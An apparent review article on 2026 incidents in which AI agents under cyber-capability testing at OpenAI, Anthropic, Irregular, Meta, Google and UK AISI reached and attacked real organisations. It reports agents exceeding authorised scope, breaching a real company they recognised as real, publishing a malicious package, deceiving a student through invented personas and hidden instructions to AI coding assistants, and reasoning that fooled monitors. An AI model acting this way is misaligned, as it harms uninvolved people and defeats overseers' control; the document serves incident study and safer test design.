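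The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how to get past a check that OpenAI was not running. As far as METR could tell, they could have submitted the flags and received full marks.

METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Understanding or gaining access to the scorer was the main motive in about 60% of cases, and finding solutions or those records in about 30%. The exact percentages are uncertain because METR did not have time to check the classifications carefully, and it says the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Still, METR's explanation fits the events better, because the agents kept going after they could produce the flags.

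If agents only want answers, a tester can help prevent another incident by keeping the answers off the internet. But if they want to understand the scorer, they may attack any system they think is connected to it, even if they are wrong. Some agents thought Hugging Face might host part of the scorer, but they found no evidence that it did. If OpenAI had told the agents exactly how it would score them, they might not have had this reason to attack. They could then have cheated by submitting the generated flags, which would have spoiled the results but not affected Hugging Face.

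The agents understood the limits of their permission. One wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another refused to take part because it recognised the activity as malicious. METR found that such concerns rarely changed what agents did. Some argued that the task was impossible and that other agents were already taking part.

No agent tried to alert a person. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it, and some of those agents wrote that they had no way to do so. A tester could provide a channel for such reports, although these agents might not have used it.

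### What the outside investigators could see

Within three days of the disclosure, other AI executives were asking OpenAI for more details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to publish a technical report, with oversight from its own Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI also let the METR and Redwood researchers into its offices for a total of six days.

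The investigators received about 1,300 records of individual runs, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the message board with 1.2 million entries. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The investigators could not search OpenAI's systems themselves or question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down.

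On their first visits, the investigators had about 285 run records, which OpenAI later estimated contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. After they pointed out the gap, OpenAI invited them back and supplied a fuller set. METR believes the final records cover a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report before publication. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty and suggested changes to emphasis and tone. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings but admits that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

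There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. METR saw no sign that the reviewing agents lied, but could not rule it out. The broad findings on scale are probably reliable because several kinds of record support them, but claims about what individual agents intended deserve more caution.

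METR also agreed not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, how far the security breach extended or whether OpenAI's proposed fixes would work. It did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, a security company, to help validate its main findings, but OpenAI's explanation of the causes has not been independently examined as closely as the agents' behaviour.

### What OpenAI changed

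On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from running and cut off outbound network access from its research sandboxes. It later removed the package service from the sandboxes. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the research model and models derived from it. Four days later, it found and shut down another version from the same family that was still running.

OpenAI now requires high-risk tests to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with two separate sets of network controls. One is at the sandbox and the other is at the surrounding group of machines, so a single fault should no longer open a path to the internet. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that agents can reach.

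High-risk tests may still use a service that provides cached web pages when they need it, but this could be a weak point. On 26 May, agents used OpenAI's web cache to create the repository and relay on Hugging Face. A cache can affect a third party if it passes on requests to change something as well as requests to read.

OpenAI is also expanding its use of AI to monitor agents' reasoning and actions. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a serious concern, and to call someone at any hour about the most severe concerns. OpenAI says the current system would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made this judgement in hindsight and METR did not test it.

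OpenAI has also changed how staff respond to alerts, because better monitoring would not have helped if staff had responded as they did on 27 June. The people on call are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule would have required them to pause the run in June, when staff had confirmed that the agents' activity was real. The company is also defining who can stop a test, which behaviour must be reported to senior staff and when to notify affected parties.

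As of 26 August, the rule still depended on people following it. OpenAI was working on software to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the alert.

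## Anthropic's tests that reached three organisations

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, on 23 July Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and began searching the records of its own security tests for similar incidents. By 24 July it had found three in which its Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes all three.

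Anthropic's agents reached the internet through a connection that was already open, without breaking out of a sandbox. OpenAI's agents had exploited flaws to reach it.

### The arrangement with Irregular

The tests ran in an environment belonging to Irregular, a Tel Aviv company that builds simulated networks to measure how well AI models can hack. Irregular has about 50 employees, according to Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm*, and its clients include several of the largest AI providers.

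Irregular supplied the simulated networks, and Anthropic supplied the model and the prompt. Each test was a capture-the-flag task, in which the agent had to retrieve a flag from a fictional company's machine. As in OpenAI's test, the models ran without safety classifiers, but they kept their ordinary safety training.

The prompt told the agent that its environment was a simulation and had no internet access. The environment did have internet access, but neither company knew. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between them. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure in setting up the controls, but has given few technical details. The time pressure is plausible, since Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the company typically has 48 to 72 hours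 to complete thousands of runs.

Falsely telling an agent that it has no internet access can be worse than telling it nothing about the network, because it gives the agent a reason to treat a public website as part of the simulation. Without that statement, the agent might recognise the website as real.

Anthropic's prompt also set no limits on where the agent could look for the flag. Irregular says the instructions in at least one scenario gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. Both accounts can be right, because instructions can give a target's location without putting everything else off limits.

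### A fictional company with a real namesake

Irregular designed one scenario to test whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from a medium-sized company. Irregular invented the company's name. It usually checks that such names do not belong to anyone, but this time it missed a little-known website.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to get the flag from the simulated company, found the real company online and broke into its systems. The agents took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run that Anthropic later studied most closely, the agent also downloaded users' email addresses and deleted an account. It stopped only when the company's system stopped responding.

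All four agents worked out that the system was real, and none stopped for that reason. Anthropic later paused a copy of one run at many points and questioned the model. The model answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When the researchers asked who had authorised it, it answered every time that its actions were not permitted. It had assumed that a system with the right name, reachable from the test, must be part of the exercise.

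Anthropic then replayed the run, both unchanged and with altered evidence. The agent acted against the real site in about 69% of the unchanged replays. Adding a record that showed a business several years old barely changed this. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. The agent already knew that the company was real, so its mistake was about permission.

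### A package that ran on 15 real systems

In another scenario, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on the package index PyPI and wait for the fictional company to install it. Early in the run, it wrote that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the concern, partly because the machines gave the year as 2026, which it took as a sign that the environment was staged.

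The agent spent most of the session trying to open an account on PyPI, and at one point looked for money to pay for a phone number. Anthropic says a human participant would probably have realised by then that this was no longer an exercise.

PyPI removed the package in less than an hour, but 15 real systems had already installed and run it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security companies that automatically install new packages to check them for malware. One of these systems leaked its credentials, and the agent used them to get into that company's live database. The agent mistook the companies' scanners for scripted characters in the exercise.

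It is hard to know whether the agent believed this. Anthropic showed the results of the agent's actions, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of them were evidence of a real system. During the run, the agent had clearly drawn that conclusion for only about 1% of its actions. The comparison probably overstates the agent's bias, because the fresh copies had not read the prompt with its false assurance.

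In another, more troubling experiment, Anthropic replayed the run from the moment when the agent was about to commit to its plan, and added evidence that the network was real. The share of replays in which the agent wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead in roughly 45% of replays, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that it had reached a live machine on the public internet reliably kept it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

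### A scan of about 9,000 targets

The third incident involved an internal research model. Its target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours, while the agent was still working on the task. While searching for the machine, the agent found that it could reach the internet, and it spent a long time testing whether that internet was real. The evidence seemed mixed. For example, the security certificates were genuine, but some replies came back implausibly fast. The agent concluded that it was inside a sealed copy of the entire internet.

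The agent scanned about 9,000 targets, treated nearby machines as part of other competitors' exercises and broke into one company's application. Later it identified the name of a real company, classed the system as out of scope and stopped.

In July, Anthropic cited this as grounds for cautious optimism, because the model that stopped was the newest of the three. But when Anthropic replayed the run from the moment of recognition, the agent stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. It might have stopped later in others. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would stop within about 120 actions in half of the replays. Anthropic warns that the decisions may not be independent, in which case the agent could carry on indefinitely.

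Telling the agent that it could end a broken task without penalty, if it gave a valid reason, worked much better. When Anthropic added this instruction, the agent ended the task in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target had gone.

### A fourth incident that the first search missed

In August, while collecting records for an outside review, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its first search had missed. One of them contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's. The agent recognised the problem and tried to end the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. The agent tried seven more times.

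Unable to quit, the agent found a third party's machine, mistook it for part of the exercise and gained administrator access. It also read one person's private information. The run ended only when the agent reached its text limit.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking, and found no other incident of similar severity. In at least three of the four incidents it found, the agent had failed at its assigned task or could no longer do it. The same was true of many of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face.

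### How rare the failures were

The July search covered 141,006 runs in which an agent could have obtained internet access, and six of those runs led to an intrusion. That is about 1 in 23,500. If every run carried the same risk and none affected another, the chance of at least one intrusion in 10,000 more runs would be:

1 − (1 − 6/141,006)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 35%

A risk that seems negligible for one run is therefore substantial for a testing programme.

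But the 35% figure assumes that the runs were alike and independent, and they were neither. Four of the six intrusions came from the scenario with the real namesake and had the same cause. If that scenario accounted for, say, 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, its intrusion rate would be 1 in 250, and 10,000 more runs of it would almost certainly produce another intrusion. The other scenarios would then have had two intrusions in 140,006 runs, and the chance of another in 10,000 more would be about 13%. If Irregular closed the open connection, the chance of reaching anyone that way would fall to almost nothing in every scenario.

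The rate also depends on what the tester counts. Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. Seven runs among Anthropic's 481 million records would be a rate of about 1 in 69 million, but many of those records had nothing to do with hacking.

METR (2026) made an initial scan of its own evaluations and found no evidence that any agent had hacked a third party. A search that finds nothing still leaves some doubt. If agents intruded in an average of 3 out of every *n* runs, a tester who made *n* independent runs would see no intrusions about 5% of the time.

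Spot checks are poor at finding failures this rare. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of records afterwards. A random sample of 1% of the runs would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of the six intrusions, and a 10% sample about a 47% chance.

Checking every run is also difficult, because an agent told to hack something looks suspicious most of the time. A monitor that caught all six intrusions but wrongly flagged 1% of the other runs would raise about 1,410 false alarms. Irregular says that its own logs are hard to monitor for this reason, and that the incidents usually happened hundreds of turns into a run. But if a test is meant to have no internet access, any successful connection to a public address is a fault, regardless of what the agent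 intended.

### Operational failure or alignment failure

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in how the companies had set up the tests than in how the models tended to behave.

There is a good case for this view. The prompt was wrong and the connection was open. The agents pursued only the task they had, worked alone and did not try to hide what they did. Closing the connection would probably have prevented all four incidents. AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches* reports that the publication Effort goes further, arguing that Anthropic and Irregular bear all of the responsibility. Effort also notes that the hacking stopped when engineers told the models not to attack real systems.

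This account does not easily explain Opus 4.7's behaviour. The model had written that the company was real, so the false statement about the internet cannot excuse its actions. A security tester who comes across a real business with the same name as the client should ask before breaking in.

Instructions did not reliably stop Mythos 5 either. When Anthropic added a reminder that only the named systems were in scope, the agent stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier.

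By September, Anthropic had changed its mind, saying it should not have made strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models wrote. It now describes two alignment problems. One is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The other is recklessness, in which a model keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

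Anthropic made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks that rewarded it for accepting that it was blocked. Employees found the other version more usable, so Anthropic released that one. The company is now reasonably confident that this was a mistake, and that leaving out the extra training contributed to the model's behaviour.

Effort's conclusion about responsibility still holds, since Anthropic trained the models as well as writing the prompt. But its conclusion about the cause does not, because the open connection explains how the agents could reach other organisations, but not why an agent that recognised a real company kept attacking it.

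Anthropic's later models seem to behave better, though not reliably. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The comparison between models is more useful than the rates, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour, and whenever a model did something severely harmful, the model had written that the situation was in some way fake, which was true.

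Anthropic did most of this analysis itself and relied heavily on AI models to classify the results. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. On 5 November, METR published a report on Anthropic's AI research, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* notes that this is separate from METR's investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published findings from that investigation yet.

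### The same fault at OpenAI, Meta and Google

Other clients of Irregular had the same problem. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google about it in late July, but that the four companies disclosed their incidents separately.

OpenAI reported its incident on 4 August, according to ComplexDiscovery. The incident was separate from the attack on Hugging Face. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* says OpenAI, too, blamed how Irregular had configured the test.

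Meta followed within days, saying that its model had exploited a vulnerability in a third party's service. Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the model was Muse Spark 1.1 and that it altered the internal environment of the company it breached. Irregular replied that this was the same issue Anthropic had already disclosed and that it involved no sandbox escape.

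Google came last, in September. Globes reports that Google's models stopped on their own when they realised they were breaking into a real website. If this was the website that Opus 4.7 attacked, the open connection did not make a sustained attack inevitable. But Anthropic's research model also stopped once and then carried on in most replays, so a fair comparison would need similar replays of Google's models.

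Irregular says the issue began with a single scenario, the one that used a real company's name. One detail in Anthropic's records fits this explanation. When Opus 4.7 got into that company's system, it found accounts apparently created by earlier intruders, including one named after capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic suspects that other AI agents left them. The badly chosen name may therefore have exposed the company to agents from several competing providers.

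The malicious package, the scan of 9,000 targets and the January intrusion each came from a different scenario in Irregular's environment, so no single scenario explains all of Anthropic's incidents. The total number of incidents is unclear. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that Irregular declined to say whether other clients had been affected and that its later post gave no total.

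Irregular argues that the incident with the namesake shows nothing notable about any particular model, because the website was poorly protected and most leading models could have broken in. This is a fair point about ability but a much weaker one about behaviour, because a model that can break into a real company may still not do so.

### What the contract has to settle

Anthropic and Irregular each ran part of the test, which made it easy for each to rely on the other. A contract between a provider and an outside tester has to assign at least the duties of checking the isolation, watching the runs, stopping them and telling the victims.

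Either company could have checked the isolation by trying to open a public web page from inside the environment. The contract should state the network setting for each test, name the person who makes this check and require a written result before the first run. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to confirm that the task can be solved and to have the model try to escape under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox.

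The provider and the tester also have to agree on the wording of the prompt. Anthropic now wants it to define what is in and out of scope, and to express limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet". An instruction still makes sense if someone has left the connection open, unlike a claim that there is no internet.

Irregular plans to check its fictional names again before each use, because someone may register a matching website after the first check. Testers could also use website names with endings that internet standards reserve for testing, because nobody can register those names. An agent might still try the same name with an ordinary ending, so testers would still need to isolate it.

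Someone also has to watch the tests while they run. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, which should have left time to intervene. In *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing* (Nolan, 2026), Charlie Eriksen, a security researcher at Aikido Security, called the apparent lack of real-time monitoring concerning.

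The watcher needs records of network traffic as well as the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. Without that reasoning, it flagged about 50%. The contractor may hold the network records while the provider holds the reasoning, so the contract has to give the watcher access to both.

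Whoever monitors a run must be able to stop it without asking the other company. If several clients share an environment, the contractor also needs to be able to stop a faulty scenario for all of them at once. Otherwise, one provider could halt its tests while another provider's agents kept attacking the same website. The contract should extend the deadline when a run is stopped, because a tester with 48 hours to finish has a reason to let a doubtful run continue. The agent also needs a working way to quit, which the early version of Opus 4.6 did not have.

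Notifying victims is the riskiest duty to leave to goodwill. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, three days after it identified the incidents, but the earliest incident was in April. Neither of the two organisations it had reached by 30 July had noticed anything. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the party that caused the harm held the main evidence and looked at it only after an unrelated event. The firm suggests that companies check whether their agreements with AI providers and testing firms require notice of incidents that start in a vendor's environment and spread to the company.

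That would not help a small business that has no agreement with either company, so the provider and the tester need to promise each other to notify anyone their agents reach. The promise should name who makes contact, set a deadline and override confidentiality between the two companies. Irregular delayed its own public account until its clients had disclosed their incidents, which is reasonable between business partners, but a company whose credentials were stolen needs to know at once. Irregular also recommends agreeing in advance how to share evidence such as the agents' records. A victim needs those records to work out which data the agent took and which passwords to replace.

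## The UK institute's test with open internet access

The UK's AISI deliberately gave agents internet access in a hacking test, whereas Anthropic and Irregular left a connection open by mistake. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in the AISI test used that access to target people who had nothing to do with the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes the most serious case, in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a stranger's software and invented people to vouch for it.

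### The design of the test

AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks and defence. Seven models attempted the two ranges, for a total of 122 runs. Each agent worked from a virtual machine with standard hacking tools.

AISI gave the agents unrestricted internet access because they needed to download tools and AISI wanted them to have what a capable human attacker has. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, as OpenAI and Anthropic had in their own tests. Both choices were standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time, although it already used finer network controls in other work.

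The virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent escaped, but no similar barrier protected the public. Willison (2026) was surprised that AISI had not restricted the network at all. With the classifiers off as well, he found it "entirely unsurprising" that the agents attacked real targets. AISI could have restricted the network, since its own sandboxing toolkit gives testers several ways to do so.

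### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the 19 events came from one agent's sustained effort in a single run, so they were not independent. If an agent opens a fake account, proposes malicious code from it and then emails the project's owner, an investigator could count three actions, but all three follow from one decision.

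Runs are a better unit. Mythos 5 went out of scope in 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 3%. Suppose the two models were equally likely to do so. The chance that Mythos 5 would account for at least nine of their ten out-of-scope runs would then be:

[35 × C(43, 9) + C(43, 10)] / C(78, 10) ≈ 1.7%

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. The result suggests a real difference between the models, but the calculation assumes that runs don't influence each other, and in this test some did. Gooding reports in *UK Cyber Test* that one Mythos 5 agent left a login credential in a public place, where agents in other runs found it and took over the account. Agents also used a shared code repository as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had used the package service. One agent's behaviour could therefore make another's more likely.

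Later experiments give better evidence. Anthropic replayed the most serious run from a chosen point, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, Kumari reports a range of 0% to 13% for three other models. This comparison may be a little unfair to Mythos 5, because the other models started from a situation they might never have got into.

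### The attempt on a stranger's project

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. The agent, running on Mythos 5, failed to get into the simulated network by permitted means, so it searched the internet for words connected with the fictional setting. By coincidence, it found two real developers. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* attributes part of the confusion to one developer's email address, which used a domain that the agent had already seen in network records inside its sandbox.

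The agent decided that a machine in the cyber range would install this developer's software, and that it could get into the range by corrupting that software. But the project had no connection with AISI or the test.

The project was myNetwork, a network-scanning program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and review each other's changes. The agent opened an account and proposed a bug fix that hid malicious code. The project's maintainer, the person in charge of it, had to accept the change before it could reach users. To persuade the maintainer, the agent sent emails and files under invented names. It also hid instructions on the site for any AI coding assistant that might read them.

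Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, came across the proposal by chance. More than 20 employers had turned him down for internships, and he was looking for projects he could help with to improve his CV. According to a Reuters report, republished by NDTV as *AI Agent Lied To A Student*, he posted a public warning that the update contained malware.

The agent denied it. It then posed as a second user, supposedly an engineer in Germany, and claimed to have reviewed the code and found it safe. In its reasoning, the agent planned to delay this comment by a few minutes so it would look independent. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was wrongly accusing someone. He tested the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for a second opinion. Both supported his suspicion. The agent rewrote its earlier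 posts and called the malware an accident, but the maintainer rejected the update.

Technical barriers limited some of the damage. When Demir tested the code, the agent briefly controlled his isolated environment but could not get further. In another run, an agent's code ran in at least 53 containers belonging to an automated GitHub service, and AISI found no sign that it got out of them. But no technical barrier would have stopped the malicious update if the maintainer had accepted it. If one of those internships had come through, the maintainer might have heard only from the agent's two accounts.

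AISI says it found no evidence of real-world harm, while Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says the actions "impacted real people and organizations". Both statements can be true. Nobody has found a system outside those containers that the agents compromised, but GitHub had to clean up after them, and Demir had to defend himself in public against two fictitious people. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the files the agent sent.

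### Why the agents went out of scope

AISI gives the agent's persistence as one cause. The agent kept looking for ways to finish a difficult task, and one way it found was deception, which nobody had told it to use.

AISI mistakenly gave some agents on the new, harder range the instructions for the old one, which prohibited the intended way in. Like many of OpenAI's agents, these agents had no permitted way to succeed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 received faulty instructions in ten runs and tried the forbidden route in seven. These are not the same ten runs as those with out-of-scope actions on the internet. The two most serious runs both had the faulty instructions. But AISI also saw agents go out of scope when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly, so the error only partly explains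 the behavior.

The prompt also set no limits on what the agents could do online. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report lists this among five possible contributing factors. AISI says it was not previously clear that models trained to behave well needed such instructions.

Another cause was that AISI had no monitoring designed for the test. Its general security monitoring eventually detected unusual traffic, but nothing checked the agents' actions as they happened.

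AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough. This may be the most useful of the five causes for other testers, because a fresh review would have given AISI a chance to catch the other faults. Testers could adopt a simple rule that permission to use the internet expires whenever the model or the task changes, as both had in this case.

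Experts disagree about how much the test's design explains the agents' behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, emphasises the role of the people who set up the test: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more worried that the agents repeatedly chose routes their operators had not authorised. He points out that several companies' models do this, although their developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent it.

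Later experiments support Hobbhahn's concern. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, placed models in simulated copies of the test. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar but weaker results in models from other providers. Mitchell is still right that people's decisions about the test determined whether this behaviour could affect anyone.

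### Putting the limits in writing

The faulty prompt placed part of a simulation off limits but did not mention real people. For a test with outside access, a written scope should name the systems the agent may attack and exclude all others. It should state what the agent may use the internet for, such as reading documentation and downloading tools, and that the agent may not open accounts, contact people or publish anything. SC Media reports that AISI is considering prompts that explicitly discourage agents from deceiving real people.

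The scope should also tell the agent that it may stop without penalty if it cannot do the task within the rules. This instruction worked well in Anthropic's replays.

Telling an agent what not to do is likely to work better than telling it that its target is real. AISI edited the agent's summary of its work so far to make clear that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, this did not reduce the rate of attacks. Anthropic had more success with a direct order not to touch a real website, at least with Opus 4.7. But agents can ignore orders too, and Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route in seven runs out of ten.

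Written limits are useful even when the agent ignores them, because they give whoever is monitoring the test something definite to check. Software can detect a new account or an outgoing email far more easily than "misuse of the internet". With written limits, the person who approves the test also knows exactly what they are approving.

Written limits still cannot give the agents permission to use other people's systems, and GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its rules.

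### The case for live internet access

A test that denies an agent internet access may underestimate what an attacker could do with the same model, because attackers use the internet. Suppose an agent fails to break into a simulated company because it does not know how one piece of software works. A real attacker would look up the manual, find a recently published flaw or download a better tool. Without internet access in the test, the tester cannot tell whether the agent lacked ability or only information.

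Such a mistake could harm many more people than the test itself. If AISI wrongly reported that a model could not carry out a serious attack, its provider might release the model with weak safeguards, and hospitals and businesses might put off improving their defences. The people harmed by the resulting attacks would not have agreed to that risk either. On this view, a test that poses a small risk to a few strangers may prevent much greater harm. Hobbhahn called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice", although he said it should have had purpose-built monitoring from the start.

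Open tests can also uncover behaviour nobody thought to look for. AISI set out to measure hacking ability, not whether an agent would deceive a student. That question would not have come up in a range with no outside people.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a more recent AISI simulation of a company network, which had strong technical defences but no real users, no human security team and none of the cloud services most organisations rely on. A range like this can test technical skill but not show what an agent would do to a person who got in its way. Simulations can also make a model look too capable. A configuration error in this one gave the agents a better starting position than AISI intended.

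### The case against it

The people at risk had no say in the test, unlike a company that hires someone to attack its network, which can set the date, warn its staff and call a halt. The maintainer of myNetwork became a target only because of a coincidence in a search result. Demir thought he was arguing with a human hacker. Neither could know that a government institute was responsible, or whom to ask to stop it.

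Researchers testing whether programmers would accept malware from a convincing stranger would normally need the programmers' consent, or an ethics committee's approval to proceed without it. AISI's agent carried out such an experiment, though AISI had not planned one. The possible benefit to the public does not by itself justify this, because the tester gains the information while strangers bear the risk, and the tester alone decides whether the information is worth that risk.

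Live access was also not fully realistic, because the target company was fictional. A human attacker can find a real company's staff, suppliers and software online, but an agent that searches for a fictional company's can only find coincidental matches. This happened to Mythos 5 here and to Opus 4.7 in Irregular's environment. The 34.5-hour run is therefore weak evidence of whether Mythos 5 could break into the range, since the model's plan depended on a connection that did not exist.

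The run revealed a great deal about the model's behaviour. But Järviniemi and colleagues later produced the same kind of behaviour in simulated copies, which shows that testers can study it without putting real people at risk. They already knew what to look for, so their result does not prove that a closed test would have discovered the behaviour first.

Realism is mainly a reason to let agents bring material into the sandbox, such as manuals, tools and reports of new flaws. Most of the harmful actions in AISI's list involved sending something out, such as a message, a file or a proposed change. The case for unrestricted access is much weaker if a tester can let material in while restricting what agents send out.

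### Designs between open and closed

An approved list of websites would not have been enough, because it would probably have included GitHub, which hosts many of the tools an agent needs for a hacking test. The tester would also have had to restrict what the agent could do there. If the agent had been able to download code but not log in or post, it could not have opened its accounts or proposed the update. Some risk would have remained, as with METR's proxy, but much less. However, the test would no longer have measured attacks that depend on outside accounts or servers.

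Another option is a local copy of the relevant tools and documentation, like the copied package index in the bug-fixing example. If the tester makes the copy on a fixed date, every model gets the same information, which also makes comparisons fairer.

To study how an agent treats people, testers can build a replica of a site like GitHub and fill it with simulated users. The usual objection is that the agent may realise the users are not real. Live access does not guarantee that an agent will believe people are real either, since Mythos 5 often decided that real people were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that the situation is simulated.

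Good behaviour in a replica is harder to interpret. Newer models did much better than Mythos 5 in the October experiments. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggests that better training may have helped, while AISI says it cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised that they were being tested.

Testers could also recruit real maintainers who agree to let an agent try to deceive them at some point in the next few months. The maintainers would have to use private copies of their projects, because they cannot consent on behalf of everyone who uses the software. Volunteers who expect an attack would be more suspicious than usual, so the test would probably underestimate how often deception works. It would still show how the agent deals with a person who can argue back.

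If a test must send things to the live internet, a person or a separate program can approve each one first. This would slow down long runs considerably.

### Detection, containment and notification

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's monitoring detected data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious update. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI also suspended internal access to the models Mythos 5, Mythos Preview, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

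AISI responded quickly, an hour after the alert, whereas OpenAI had decided in June to let its run continue, but the out-of-scope activity had begun as early as 25 July. AISI noticed it because an agent happened to use a network that attracts attention. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring" and that the cases at AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta shared a lack of oversight.

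AISI then reviewed all 122 runs, which contained 212,840 messages. Before publishing its report on 4 August, it told GitHub what had happened. AISI and GitHub removed what the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted Demir, the maintainer and other affected parties, who heard about the incident within days or weeks. By contrast, one organisation whose systems Anthropic's agents had entered in April did not hear until late July.

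The law firm Lowenstein Sandler sees attribution and evidence as emerging legal questions in cases like this one. Nobody outside AISI could have traced the fake accounts to the institute from what they saw on GitHub. The affected people learned the truth because AISI kept full records and chose to tell them.

### What AISI changed and later learned

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, monitoring that can block actions during a run, and better test design, including checks that the agent can solve each task in the intended way. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, says the institute has made all three changes, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, and can resume most of its testing. Open internet access is no longer standard in its cyber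 tests, and staff now have to justify it each time.

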